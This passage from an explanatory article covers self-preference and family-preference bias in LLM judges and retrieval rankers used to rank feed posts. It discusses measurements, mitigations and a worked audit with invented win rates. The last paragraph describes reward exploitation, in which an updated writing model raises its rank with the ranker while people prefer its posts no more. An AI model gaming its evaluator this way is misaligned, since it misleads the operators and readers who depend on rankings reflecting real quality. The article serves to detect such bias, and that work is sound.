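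Rotating judges suits audits and leaderboards, where each writer has many texts. In a feed, each post would get only one judge, and its rank would depend on which judge it got. On MT-Bench, the Llama judge gave even the weakest model an average of 8.39, while the Qwen judge gave no model more than 8.02. The operator could adjust for strictness, but that wouldn't remove a judge's preference for particular styles.

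### Asking narrower questions

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had the same judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than overall. The majority of the five choices decided the result. A familiar style might sway an overall impression more easily than five separate comparisons.

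To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models and kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers, but nine significantly favoured other models' answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all.

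The narrower questions reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four judges that had shown it strongly. Most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three must have been only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning first did not work as well, and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

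All the answers came from AI models, so the experiment doesn't show whether narrower questions would help human writers. Yang and colleagues also say they could not fully separate self-preference from family preference.

### Correcting search models

The small search models that gather candidates don't follow written instructions, so they have to be corrected through their training or embeddings. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference for AI text by changing the irrelevant examples used in training, but this somewhat reduced search quality. Training on human-written passages is less dependable, since it had opposite effects on Contriever in the two collections Xion and Nejdl tested.

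Huang and colleagues also corrected existing search models without retraining them. They averaged the shift in embeddings from human passages to AI versions of the same passages, scaled it to length 1, and called the result *n*. For a passage with embedding *v*, the correction is

corrected *v* = *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*

One correction removes the part of an embedding that lies along the human-to-AI direction, *n*. The estimate of *n* comes from 1,100 pairs of passages, none of them from the collection under test. Across five collections, the correction left 10% of the original bias in the retriever ANCE and between 48% and 67% in four other retrievers.

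The correction still reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests when passages by Qwen3-32B replaced the original AI passages, which came from Llama 2. It therefore works on AI text from more than one family, which makes it suited to correcting a general preference for AI text. But the direction it removes overlaps with the one that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones, so an operator should check search quality before and after applying it. A language model that ranks the results later can also bring the bias back.

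### Information from outside the models

Human ratings can reveal a mistake that all the models make, which model ratings can't, but they are expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people rate each of 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, or $2.50 to $3.75 per answer, while scoring them with two models cost $77.81. At those prices, an operator can have people rate a sample but not a whole feed.

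Human ratings are noisy, too. The two annotators retained in *Who Judges Matters* gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of pairs. Where they agreed, the panel of models matched them 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42.1% of the time. Ratings like these are more useful for averages over hundreds of texts than for settling a single comparison.

Some claims can be checked without asking for an opinion, for example by running a program or looking up a date. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference in four models on tasks with verifiable instructions. But Pombal and colleagues found that judges could wrongly pass their own answers even on instructions that a program can verify. The safest course is to use the result of the check instead of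 the judge's verdict. Checks can remove false posts, but they can't determine which of two accurate posts should rank higher.

None of the experiments above measured the effect of random exposure or provenance labels, so both remain proposals, supported by reasoning about how they would work. Random exposure reserves a small share of places, perhaps 1%, for posts drawn at random from everything that passes the spam and safety checks. The posts must be drawn before the ranker's first filter and shown in random positions. This reveals how readers respond to posts the ranker would otherwise have kept from them. If two groups of posts each get 50,000 such views and about 4% of views lead to a like, the difference between their like rates is accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point. The margin of error is wider if a few posts get most of the views.

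Suppose posts from the ranker's own family fill 63% of the top places, but readers like them and other posts equally on average when posts are placed at random. Average reader response then can't explain the lead, although it might still arise if quality varies more widely in one group than in the other. Training the ranker on responses to randomly placed posts would also weaken the click loop, because the ranker's earlier choices did not decide who saw those posts. But random placement can't correct for readers' own habits, such as replying to posts that make them angry.

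Provenance labels record which model wrote a text. They belong in a log that auditors can read and the ranker can't, since Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, even when the label was false. A platform can record which model wrote text in its own drafting tool, but not text that people paste in from elsewhere. Wrong labels make differences between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 20% of the labels in each are wrong, a true gap of 10 points would look like 6.

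Reserving human text for training protects later versions of the writing model. Shumailov et al. and Ferbach et al. found that keeping real data helped in small experiments, though none used a ranker from the writing model's family. The human text must also be unselected, because posts taken from the top of a feed already reflect the ranker's preferences.

### A worked audit

Suppose a platform's drafting tool and ranker both come from family A, and the operator is considering a ranker from family B. The operator prepares 2,000 briefs, each listing the facts that a post must contain. For each brief, a person and one model from each of families A, B and C write a post. A weakness of the résumé study was that a writer could win by adding facts, which the shared brief prevents. The writing models should differ from the rankers, because the audit is meant to measure family preference rather than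 self-preference.

Each ranker compares every AI-written post with the human post for the same brief, in both orders and with the writers' names hidden. Human raters compare 400 of these pairs for each AI writer, also without knowing who wrote which post. The table gives invented results for how often the AI-written post wins.

| Writer of the AI post | Ranker A | Ranker B | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
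| Family A | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| Family B | 65% | 69% | 50% |
| Family C | 63% | 61% | 48% |

Ranker A supports family A's posts 8 points more than family B's. That isn't a measure of family preference, because family A's posts may be better. Comparing the two rankers on family A's posts holds quality fixed and also gives 8 points, but ranker A may simply favour AI text more than ranker B does. Subtracting the same difference for family B's posts removes that possibility as well:

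family preference = ½ × [(73 − 65) − (65 − 69)] = 6 points

The formula gives the average for the two families. Family C has no related ranker, so its posts show how much the rankers differ in general. Ranker A supports them 2 points more than ranker B does. Subtracting 2 from family A's 8-point difference leaves 6, and adding 2 to family B's 4-point difference also gives 6.

The operator isolates the general preference for AI text by comparing human raters with rankers judging posts from other model families. Ranker B favors posts from A and from C by 13 points more than the raters do, and ranker A favors posts from B and from C by 15 points more. This comparison treats the human verdict as the standard, so any real merit the raters missed would count as bias.

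Switching to ranker B would lower the win rate of family A's posts from 73% to 65%, still 13 points above the raters' figure, and raise family B's from 65% to 69%. The switch would therefore mainly move an advantage from family A to family B. To help people who write without AI, the operator would need to correct the general preference for AI-written posts.

With 2,000 briefs, the estimate of family preference has a margin of error of about 2 points. With 500, the margin would be about 4 points, which is close to the size of the effect. The human win rates have margins of about 5 points, small enough to detect a general preference of 13 to 15 points but not a 2-point difference in quality between families A and B. At the rates Yang and colleagues assume, these 1,200 human comparisons would cost $3,000 to $4,500 if each takes as long as rating one answer.

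*Who Judges Matters* also recommends reporting how often changing the order changes the winner. A rate above half, as with the Gemma judge in that study, means that the verdicts depend mainly on position, which can hide a real preference.

Win rates still don't show how many people would see each post. To estimate that, the operator can mix the test posts with an ordinary day's posts, run the whole ranking process with each ranker, and count how many posts by each writer reach the top.

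Repeating the audit with new briefs whenever the writer changes can also reveal reward exploitation. Suppose an update raises family A's win rate with ranker A from 73% to 80%, while its win rate with human raters stays at 52%. The new version is better at earning a high rank but no better at writing posts that people prefer. If its win rate with ranker B also rises, the same techniques work on both rankers, and changing rankers won't solve the problem.
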